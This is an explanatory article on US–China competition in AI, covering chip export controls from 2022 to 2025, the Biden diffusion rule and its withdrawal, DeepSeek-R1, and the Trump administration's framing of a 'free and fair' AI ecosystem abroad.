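# US–China competition in frontier AI and the American policy of a "free and fair" AI ecosystem abroad

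## What the two countries compete over, and what "free and fair" means

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military strength. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

Since October 2022 Washington has restricted which advanced chips China can buy, and since 2025 it has also urged other countries to build on American AI. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which President Trump signed that July, aims for worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". China is trying to win over many of the same countries with models that anyone can download, AI for factories and public services, and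 a new international organisation. "A free and fair AI ecosystem" summarises what the United States promises abroad. An ecosystem here means the companies, products and customers that depend on a common technology.

### The AI stack

The AI stack is the industry's name for the layers an AI service depends on, from power stations at the bottom to the program a customer uses at the top. Trump's order lists five parts: hardware (which also covers cloud services and networks), data, models, security and applications. It leaves out energy, which every other layer depends on. Despite the order's list, *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reported a great deal of confusion about the term inside and outside government, and the Commerce Department asked companies whether the definition needed clarifying.

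China is stronger in energy. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about four fifths of it solar and wind, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Over four years, China added as much capacity as the whole American grid has. American developers warn of a power shortage for their data centres.

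The United States leads in chips, with help from its allies. American firms such as Nvidia design the most powerful AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China cannot buy those machines, so its factories pass each wafer through older equipment several times, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chinese suppliers still won nearly 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, according to figures Chan cited. Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, makes up for weaker chips by wiring many together. The resulting systems use more power than American ones for the same work, but China's plentiful electricity makes this less of a disadvantage.

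The American lead is widest in data centres and cloud computing. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The Chinese figure understates the compute that Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

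It is harder to say which country leads in data. Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. The most advanced US models are some months ahead of China's, but China leads in downloadable models. The United States also seems to be ahead in security, since the US government's testing centre and others have found Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or manipulate into ignoring their safeguards.

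In AI applications, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in software and commercial services and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. This division is rough, since Chan named two American systems, Waymo and Tesla's, as the world leaders in self-driving technology, which is also physical AI. But Chan doubted that American robot makers could match the scale of Chinese production. The Chinese firm Unitree alone reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

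### Three contests

The United States and China compete in at least three AI contests, though politicians speak of one race. A country can lead in one contest while it falls behind in another.

Laboratories compete to build the most capable model, and several hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work as well as people can. Compute matters a great deal in this competition, and Chan judged that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the outcome depended only on compute and AGI. In Chan's account, Chinese policymakers instead want a general-purpose technology that raises output in manufacturing, medicine, education and government, and they are running "several different AI races" at once.

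Which country leads in the contest for the widest use depends on the measure. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, defined victory as most of the world running on American chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes him as saying "the metric is market share". Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but nobody has a reliable count for Chinese systems. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that over three quarters of them live outside the United States (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Chan pointed instead to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on which Chinese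 models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Both claims can be true, since chatting with an American service and downloading a Chinese model are different kinds of use.

A model's capability and how widely it is used are only loosely connected. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) says Chinese models can reshape the world market without being the best, if they are useful, available and widely adopted. The undecided customers are mostly in poorer and middle-income countries. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya among the countries that American strategy had mostly overlooked in favour of a few wealthy states such as the United Arab Emirates. Cronin's *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* argues that the decisive competition is over which digital infrastructure dozens of emerging economies choose,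 more than over the narrowing gap between the best models.

The third contest is over rules and standards, which include laws, international norms and the technical specifications that let products work together. The Trump administration expects to win it by winning the market. It wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS (2025) reprinted with comments, that "[w]hoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It has little interest in negotiating such rules, and Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that it totally rejects global governance of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was a little more open in June 2026, when Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported talks with allies on cyberattacks and deepfakes. China, by contrast, takes its case to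 the United Nations, in what *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) calls a diplomatic offensive.

Market share probably does not bring control of the rules. American AI products are widely used in Europe, but the European Union has still written its own AI law. Helberg went to Brussels in April 2026 to complain about the effects of European regulation.

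Selling chips to China can help the United States in one layer while hurting it in another, so it matters which contest a policy is meant to win. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2025 that such sales defeat their own purpose because even older American chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that every chip Nvidia sells in China takes revenue from Huawei and slows its progress. Amodei was thinking mainly of models and Krishnan mainly of chips.

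### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and pay for the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with enough compute can then run the model privately, retrain it on local languages or records, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

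Customers of a closed model don't have to run it themselves, and until recently nearly all of the best models were closed. But these customers depend on the company that provides the model. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed how applications connect to its older GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. The same essay cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance.

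That revenue explains much of the national pattern. Leading American laboratories keep their best models closed to protect a profitable business, though Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also offer smaller open-weight models. Chinese laboratories, short of compute and foreign customers, give models away to win developers. Some American companies want the United States to release more open models too. According to a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, the test of American leadership is a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not a single frontier model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the cloud computing on which such models run. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case and denies that open-weight systems are inherently less secure.

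A downloaded open-weight model still behaves as its developer trained it to. It may, for example, avoid a political subject, though a skilled user can often retrain it.

### What an export licence does

Export controls usually require exporters to ask permission, and only sometimes ban an export outright. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Officials can approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions, for instance on resale or data-centre security. The rules also specify whether officials start from a presumption of approval, which leaves mostly paperwork and delay, or a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban.

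American export controls also apply outside the United States. A buyer in a third country may need a new licence before passing a chip on, and some rules cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The first Trump administration used those rules to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making chips for Huawei.

Licensing works best on physical goods with few makers, such as advanced chips. A government can also restrict a closed model, because the provider controls who logs in. Washington briefly curbed foreign access to two Anthropic models in 2026. Helberg defended the step as protection for infrastructure in an interview, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep its lead* (Seth, 2026). But nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

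Trump's order promotes exports, but every package that companies propose for government backing must still comply with export controls. One part of the US government may therefore urge a foreign buyer to make a purchase while another decides whether to allow it.

### Where "free and fair" comes from

No official American text on AI appears to use the phrase "free and fair". It summarizes American policy and has no legal definition that a buyer could enforce. The words "free" and "fair" have separate histories.

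The word "free" comes from internet policy. American governments promoted a "free and open internet" from Hillary Clinton's January 2010 speech on internet freedom to the April 2022 Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which dozens of countries endorsed. They meant free expression, free movement of information, and connection without undue restriction. Under President Biden, the State Department widened the goal to an open and rights-respecting "digital ecosystem".

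In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied the idea to AI in *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI*. Its 21 signatories are mostly think tanks, and none is a government. The declaration uses "free" to mean the freedom to create and use AI for legitimate purposes, not free of charge. "Open" means transparency, above all that governments do not tamper with models' outputs, and it covers closed models as well as open-weight ones. The signatories asked governments not to restrict exports of models and training data beyond what legitimate security concerns require. The declaration does not mention chips or use the word "fair".

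The word "fair" has entered AI policy through both competition policy and trade and security policy. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department joined the British and European competition authorities in a *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products*, which called for "fair, open, and competitive markets". They were concerned about powerful technology companies, most of them American. In trade and security policy, the June 2026 *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, lists "fair competition" beside trusted collaboration and economic security but does not define it.

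### Six tests

Split into claims that evidence can support or refute, the phrase yields three tests of "free" and three of "fair".

1. Is the offer private and market-led? In South Korea in August 2025 Kratsios promised to "free the power of private industry" (Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*), and Helberg describes China's approach as state-led. Government financing, a government share of sales and government orders about whom to serve all count against the claim.

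2. Is it uncensored? OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2025 that American-led AI rests on values like freedom and transparency (OpenAI). The test is whether any government dictates what a model may say. It applies to Chinese political censorship, and also to the demand in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that models bought by federal agencies reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas", since officials would have to decide which is which.

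3. Can the buyer choose, and later leave? "They build it; it's yours", Kratsios said in New Delhi, and disclaimed any wish to lock customers in. A buyer is free in this sense if it can also deal with China, can change supplier at a bearable cost, and keeps its access when Washington changes its mind.

4. Is it free of subsidy and theft? Complaints about Chinese state money and about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, belong here. So do the federal loans, guarantees and equity investments that Trump's order makes available to American exporters.

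5. Do buyers get equal terms? Kratsios criticised a Biden-era rule for putting India in a "supposed second tier". By that standard, countries in similar positions should get similar chips and models, under published rules and not by individual bargain.

6. Can rivals compete? The rivals include smaller American firms, the buyer's own companies and Chinese suppliers. Three companies control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing, by the figure in the Brookings essay on open intelligence, and can favour their own models.

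The buyer's freedom to choose and leave is the most disputed of these. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes full-stack exports as a way to make partners dependent. Helberg (2026) replies in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries which each rebuild the stack at home will waste billions on copies of outdated technology. In Helberg's example, the United States had no national maker of 5G network equipment, bought from allies, and prospered by building software and cloud services on top. The example is weaker than it looks because the United States could choose among several foreign suppliers, none of which also controlled its cloud, models and applications. A full-stack package can give firms under one foreign government control of all of these. The choice of suppliers may also be narrowing. In *The US is about to make its allies pick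 a side*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they cannot belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

Some of the tests conflict. A cheap federal loan breaks the rule against subsidy, yet it may give a poor country a new choice. A chip ban aimed at China's army restricts trade, but for a reason that even the 2023 declaration allows. None of the six covers the everyday sense of "free", that something costs nothing. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) contrasts Washington's market-driven approach with Beijing's open-source one. A ministry with a small budget may care more about downloading software at no charge than about whether the market is free.

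## From chip controls on China to limits for most of the world, 2022 to May 2025

The Biden administration's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. Its last, in January 2025, required a licence for exports to every country, with exceptions for close allies. Both relied on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips.

### Denying China the chips and the machines to make them

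On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* introduced a licence requirement for sending China the most advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and many of the machines used to make them. The bureau expected China's armed forces to use AI to plan faster and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also expected the same computers to improve weapons design, including for weapons of mass destruction, and to help the state watch its citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves technology between companies and the army, so a chip sold to a civilian laboratory might not stay there. The controls therefore covered the whole country, whereas older ones had mostly targeted particular military buyers.

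The controls on chipmaking machinery were as important as those on chips. A ban on chips alone would have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market while still letting them buy the machinery to supply it.

The rule also reflected a more ambitious aim than the long-standing American policy of staying a generation or two ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that such a lead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

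The bureau issued the rule before taking comments, later explaining that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. In one comment, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap that American suppliers left. This was an early version of an argument that came to dominate the debate. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes, and that it would keep its controls as focused as it could.

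### The gaps closed in 2023

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the connection speed and legally sold China two slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, which were still very good for training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power per square millimetre of silicon. The second measure stops manufacturers from dividing one forbidden chip into several permitted ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits and sold it in China until the Trump administration required a licence in April 2025.

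The other gaps were geographical, since a Chinese company could buy chips through a third country or a subsidiary based in one. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to many more countries that the US lists as security concerns, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also covered any company with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company was based. Officials would presume approval of licence applications for most of the newly covered countries and denial for the embargoed ones, so the change was meant more to let Washington monitor sales to the Gulf than to stop them.

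In October 2024 the bureau created a fast route for approved foreign data centres, and in December it restricted more chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. By then officials were worrying about a gap in their earlier rules, which treated even small numbers of chips as dangerous in China but set no general limit on very large numbers elsewhere.

### What "democratic values" meant

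The Biden administration presented American leadership in AI as serving democratic values, an idea close to the "rights-respecting" digital ecosystem that its State Department promoted. This position concerned both how people should use AI and which countries should hold the most powerful systems. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden warned that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and make human rights abuses easier.

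The January 2025 rule turned the claim about use into an enforceable condition. According to AGORA's archive copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company that wanted advance approval for its data centres needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. It also had to make sure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the abusive collection of genetic data. These conditions applied to American companies as well.

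Values had less to do with how the rule sorted countries. The official criteria for the top group were whether a government had measures to keep chips from reaching adversaries, and whether its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. All 18 foreign members were democracies, so democracy seems to have been necessary in practice. But it was clearly not sufficient, because India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil are also democracies and got the same default limits as Saudi Arabia.

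### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Biden left office. "Diffusion" here means the spread of chips and models across borders. The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

The top group consisted of the United States and Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

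China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, were at the bottom. Nothing changed for them, and officials continued to deny export license applications by default.

Every other country fell into the middle group, from Poland and Israel to Indonesia and Kenya. Officials would presume approval of a middle-group buyer's application until the chips licensed to its country reached a cap for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse applications after that. A government could get its country's cap raised to as much as double the original by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The location of the parent company also mattered, so a Brazilian firm's subsidiary in Germany did not count as German.

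### How many chips the cap allowed

The bureau set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in neural-network arithmetic, counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's scores at different lengths similar, since a chip usually handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

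The H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's datasheet gives the main version 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but with an asterisk. The figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the calculations, which Nvidia describes as doubling the standard rate. The export rules count the standard rate, so the figure has to be halved:

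1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit figure, 3,958, gives the same answer: half of it is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. A data-centre chip needed a licence from 4,800 upwards, so the H100 was more than three times over the line. The country cap then converts as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

That is about 50,000 H100s for a whole country over three years. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to 35 megawatts before cooling, enough for a substantial data centre but not a leading one. Elon Musk's xAI had installed about twice as many in a single cluster in Memphis by late 2024. Because the bureau set the cap in processing power, it would cover fewer chips as they improved. Nvidia's next-generation B200 scores about 36,000, so the cap would cover only about 22,000 of them.

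### Company authorisations

The 50,000 figure, the best-known fact about the rule, is a little misleading because several kinds of chip imports did not count against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that an approved data-centre company would have its own allowance, separate from the country's. Small orders needed only a notice or certificate.

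| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, with full government assurances | 1,580 million | about 100,000 |
| Nationally approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Nationally approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

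Each national authorisation let one company build in one country, and several companies could hold authorisations for the same country. The bureau set the rising limits so that each company's clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size the bureau expected the most advanced models to need.

Companies from the top group could apply for a universal authorisation, a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. An approved company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole ordinary cap, but had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

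For approval at either level, data centres had to meet a demanding US government security standard and pass a yearly outside audit. They could have no windows in the server core, and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Owners had to report their chips twice a year, and also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese suppliers.

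This last condition is hard to reconcile with a buyer's freedom to deal with both sides. An Indonesian company could keep its Chinese equipment and ask for a licence under the country cap, or give up that equipment and seek the far larger allowance. The arrangement favoured the big American cloud companies over local rivals, because a local company's authorisation also depended on an agreement between its government and the United States.

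### The control on closed model weights

The rule also included the first American export control on the weights of AI models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, with a presumption of denial for companies based outside the top group. Companies based in the top group were exempt if they stored the weights securely.

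The bureau placed no new restriction on access through an API, so a bank in Chile could keep sending questions to an American model, but it could not easily get a copy of the model's weights. Having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards, and a theft of the weights cannot be undone.

The bureau left out open-weight models because it judged that their benefits to small companies and researchers outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best open-weight one, since an adversary would gain nothing by stealing it. No open-weight model was then known to have passed the threshold. The exemption applied no matter who had published the open-weight model, so a better one from a Chinese laboratory could narrow the American control. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its widely noticed R1 model a week after the rule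 appeared.

### The case for the rule

The bureau first addressed smuggling and diversion, citing public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials could see where large shipments were going and attach conditions before the chips left.

A second argument concerned training abroad. Developers planned clusters many times larger than any in existence, and some were considering building them outside the United States. If the largest clusters moved to countries with weaker security, the weights of the best models would be created there, and American influence over them would depend on the host government. The percentage limits addressed this by keeping the largest share at home while still letting American companies build overseas, which the bureau accepted they might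 need to do to stay ahead.

The bureau also argued that if other countries received the largest clusters a generation late, officials would have time to learn what each generation of models could do and prepare safeguards. This argument depends on the United States keeping a lead of about a year, which looked less plausible by the end of January 2025 than it had in the first half of the month.

The argument about large clusters is stronger than the one about smuggling. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide, so a cap on its size can at least be checked. Smugglers deal in smaller quantities, and the rule let each buyer in the middle group take about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Anthropic, which supported the framework, asked for a lower threshold in April 2025 for this reason. It also asked for more enforcement funding.

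### The case against

On the day the rule appeared, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called it "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. He also complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This was overstated, because an exception let companies ship chips to most of the world without a licence if the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia had a great deal to lose from caps on its sales, but that doesn't make its argument about competitiveness wrong.

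Microsoft's position is more informative because the company was well placed to get a universal authorisation. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that it could meet the security standards. In February he nevertheless asked the Trump administration to remove the caps on the middle group while keeping the security conditions. He was concerned that the caps would weaken customers' confidence in future supply. A customer in Poland or India that expected to need more computing power in five years would hesitate to build on American technology if Washington might cut off the supply, and might look for another supplier before reaching any limit. Smith compared the danger with 5G, where Chinese companies had won much of the world market for network equipment.

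Several governments objected to being ranked. The top group included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Poland, a NATO ally and a large buyer of American weapons, was in the same group as countries that had no alliance with the United States. Trump's officials later made the same complaint on India's behalf.

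The framework had a mixed record on equal treatment. It treated close allies differently for reasons the bureau stated only in general terms. But it published its limits, and every country in the middle group started with the same one. A government could look up what it was entitled to without first negotiating with the White House.

The two sides disagreed about Chinese suppliers largely because they were considering different periods, and both could have been right. The rule's supporters could point out that the 2022 controls on machinery kept Chinese factories from making enough good AI chips even for China, so a buyer who reached the American cap would have had nowhere else to buy them. Microsoft and Nvidia were thinking about later years, when Chinese output would be greater and buyers would remember how Washington had treated them.

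### Withdrawal in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, officials' main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. They promised a replacement but gave no timetable or details of its contents, according to *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chip sales to the Gulf went ahead under individual agreements instead.

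The administration remained worried about China after it withdrew the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that the bureau issued the same day, on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion, and on China's own advanced chips. The bureau at first announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, on the theory that Huawei had made them with American technology. Within days it softened this to a warning about the risks. The administration had criticised the caps for pushing buyers towards Huawei, and it was also trying to deter them from buying Huawei's chips by raising the legal risk.

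Nobody could have tested the prediction about Chinese suppliers by then, because no company had yet had to comply with the caps. A fair test would look at whether buyers in a country that had reached its cap turned to Huawei or went without. The bureau last updated its public count of licensed chips on 10 February. Some buyers may have changed their plans in anticipation of the caps, but four months is a short time for a data-centre contract.

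The evidence on supply favoured the rule, at least for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's own head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. The clearest evidence against the rule was that Chinese suppliers gained a large share of their home market after the controls of 2022 and 2023. But Chinese buyers had lost legal access to the best American chips, and their government was pressing them to buy Chinese ones. A buyer in Poland or Indonesia would have faced neither condition until its country had used up its first 50,000 chips.

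## The lead as national strategy and support for industry at home, from January 2025

The chip controls of 2022 to 2025 were based on the assumption that a country short of advanced chips would fall behind in frontier AI. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to refute this. Over the following year, his administration made staying ahead in AI an explicit national goal and supported the domestic industry with faster permits, federal investment and pressure on state regulators.

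### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach with its o1 model in September 2024 and kept the method secret. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives R1's reasoning the same rating as o1's. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Developers who didn't want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

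DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. It trained a general model called V3, released in December 2024, and then taught it to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company worked out the cost of the first stage by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip:

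2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The second stage cost another $294,000, a figure DeepSeek disclosed only in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The $5.6 million covered one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and the smaller experiments behind the design. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Many people nevertheless compared the cost of this one run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

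DeepSeek's training was still efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta needed 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than V3. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many chip hours. Much of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for any one token.

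V3 had attracted little attention outside the field, but R1 came with a free chatbot that topped Apple's American download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Investors worried that cheaper models would threaten Nvidia and other leading firms, according to the Reuters report in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Developers might have bought fewer chips if a good model needed only a tenth as many, but they kept buying more, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

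Critics of the export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. In R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, published by a free-market think tank in the spring of 2025, the authors argued that China's AI industry was "exploding, not slowing" and that Washington should put more effort into promoting its own technology. A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

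6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's last rule started to control the weights of closed models.

Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 fitted a steady decline in training costs that also benefited American companies. He expected those companies to spend the savings on even larger models, so access to chips would matter more.

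R1 was weak evidence for either side, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. These were H800s, altered chips that the 2022 rule allowed and the 2023 revision banned, and Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek had received them before the ban. R1 therefore showed the effect of the gap in the 2022 rule, but was little evidence of how well the revision worked. It did show that controls could not keep a skilled Chinese laboratory from coming close to the frontier, though they could still limit how many experiments the laboratory ran and how many customers it served. The two sides still disagreed over whether that limit was worth the sales that American companies gave up.

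### How the administration defined winning

Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had already revoked Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Vice President JD Vance gave the first full account of the new approach on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The Spectator quoted him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard, worldwide" and that the United States would be the preferred partner of foreign governments and businesses. He also promised AI free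 from ideological bias, and laws that would keep large and small developers on "a level playing field".

Much of the speech criticized European law. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. Vance objected to the European Union's rules on online content and to the cost of its privacy law for small firms. He invited other countries to copy the American model if it suited them, but said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. A partner that bought American AI could therefore expect a dispute if it regulated the companies selling it.

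The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and divides the work into three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, research, support for open-weight models, and the use of AI in government and industry. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. Under the third, international diplomacy and security, agencies would export American AI to allies and tighten controls on China. The plan consists mainly of recommendations to federal agencies, so most of it needed further orders, rules or money to take effect.

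The plan was less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. It conceded that researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it recommended government research on understanding and controlling models. But it told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks.

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released in December, lists five vital interests abroad. One is to ensure that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". The strategy also rejects global domination as a goal for the United States, five months after the administration announced a race for global dominance in AI. The two statements are compatible if dominance means having the most customers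 and domination means ruling other countries.

That distinction is hard to maintain in the strategy's chapter on the Western Hemisphere, where the administration wrote that agreements with the countries most dependent on the United States "must be sole-source contracts for our companies", meaning contracts without competing bidders. It also wrote that it would try to push out foreign companies that build infrastructure. The passage concerns business in general and does not mention AI, but a government that applied it to data centres would fail the tests of choice and open competition. The strategy also includes "fairness" among its principles, but defines it as other countries treating the United States fairly.

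The strategy also dropped the language of democratic values that Biden's officials had used. The administration said it would seek good commercial relations without imposing democratic change on countries with other traditions. It offered possible advantages in trade and technology sharing to countries that took on more of their region's defence and aligned their export controls with American ones.

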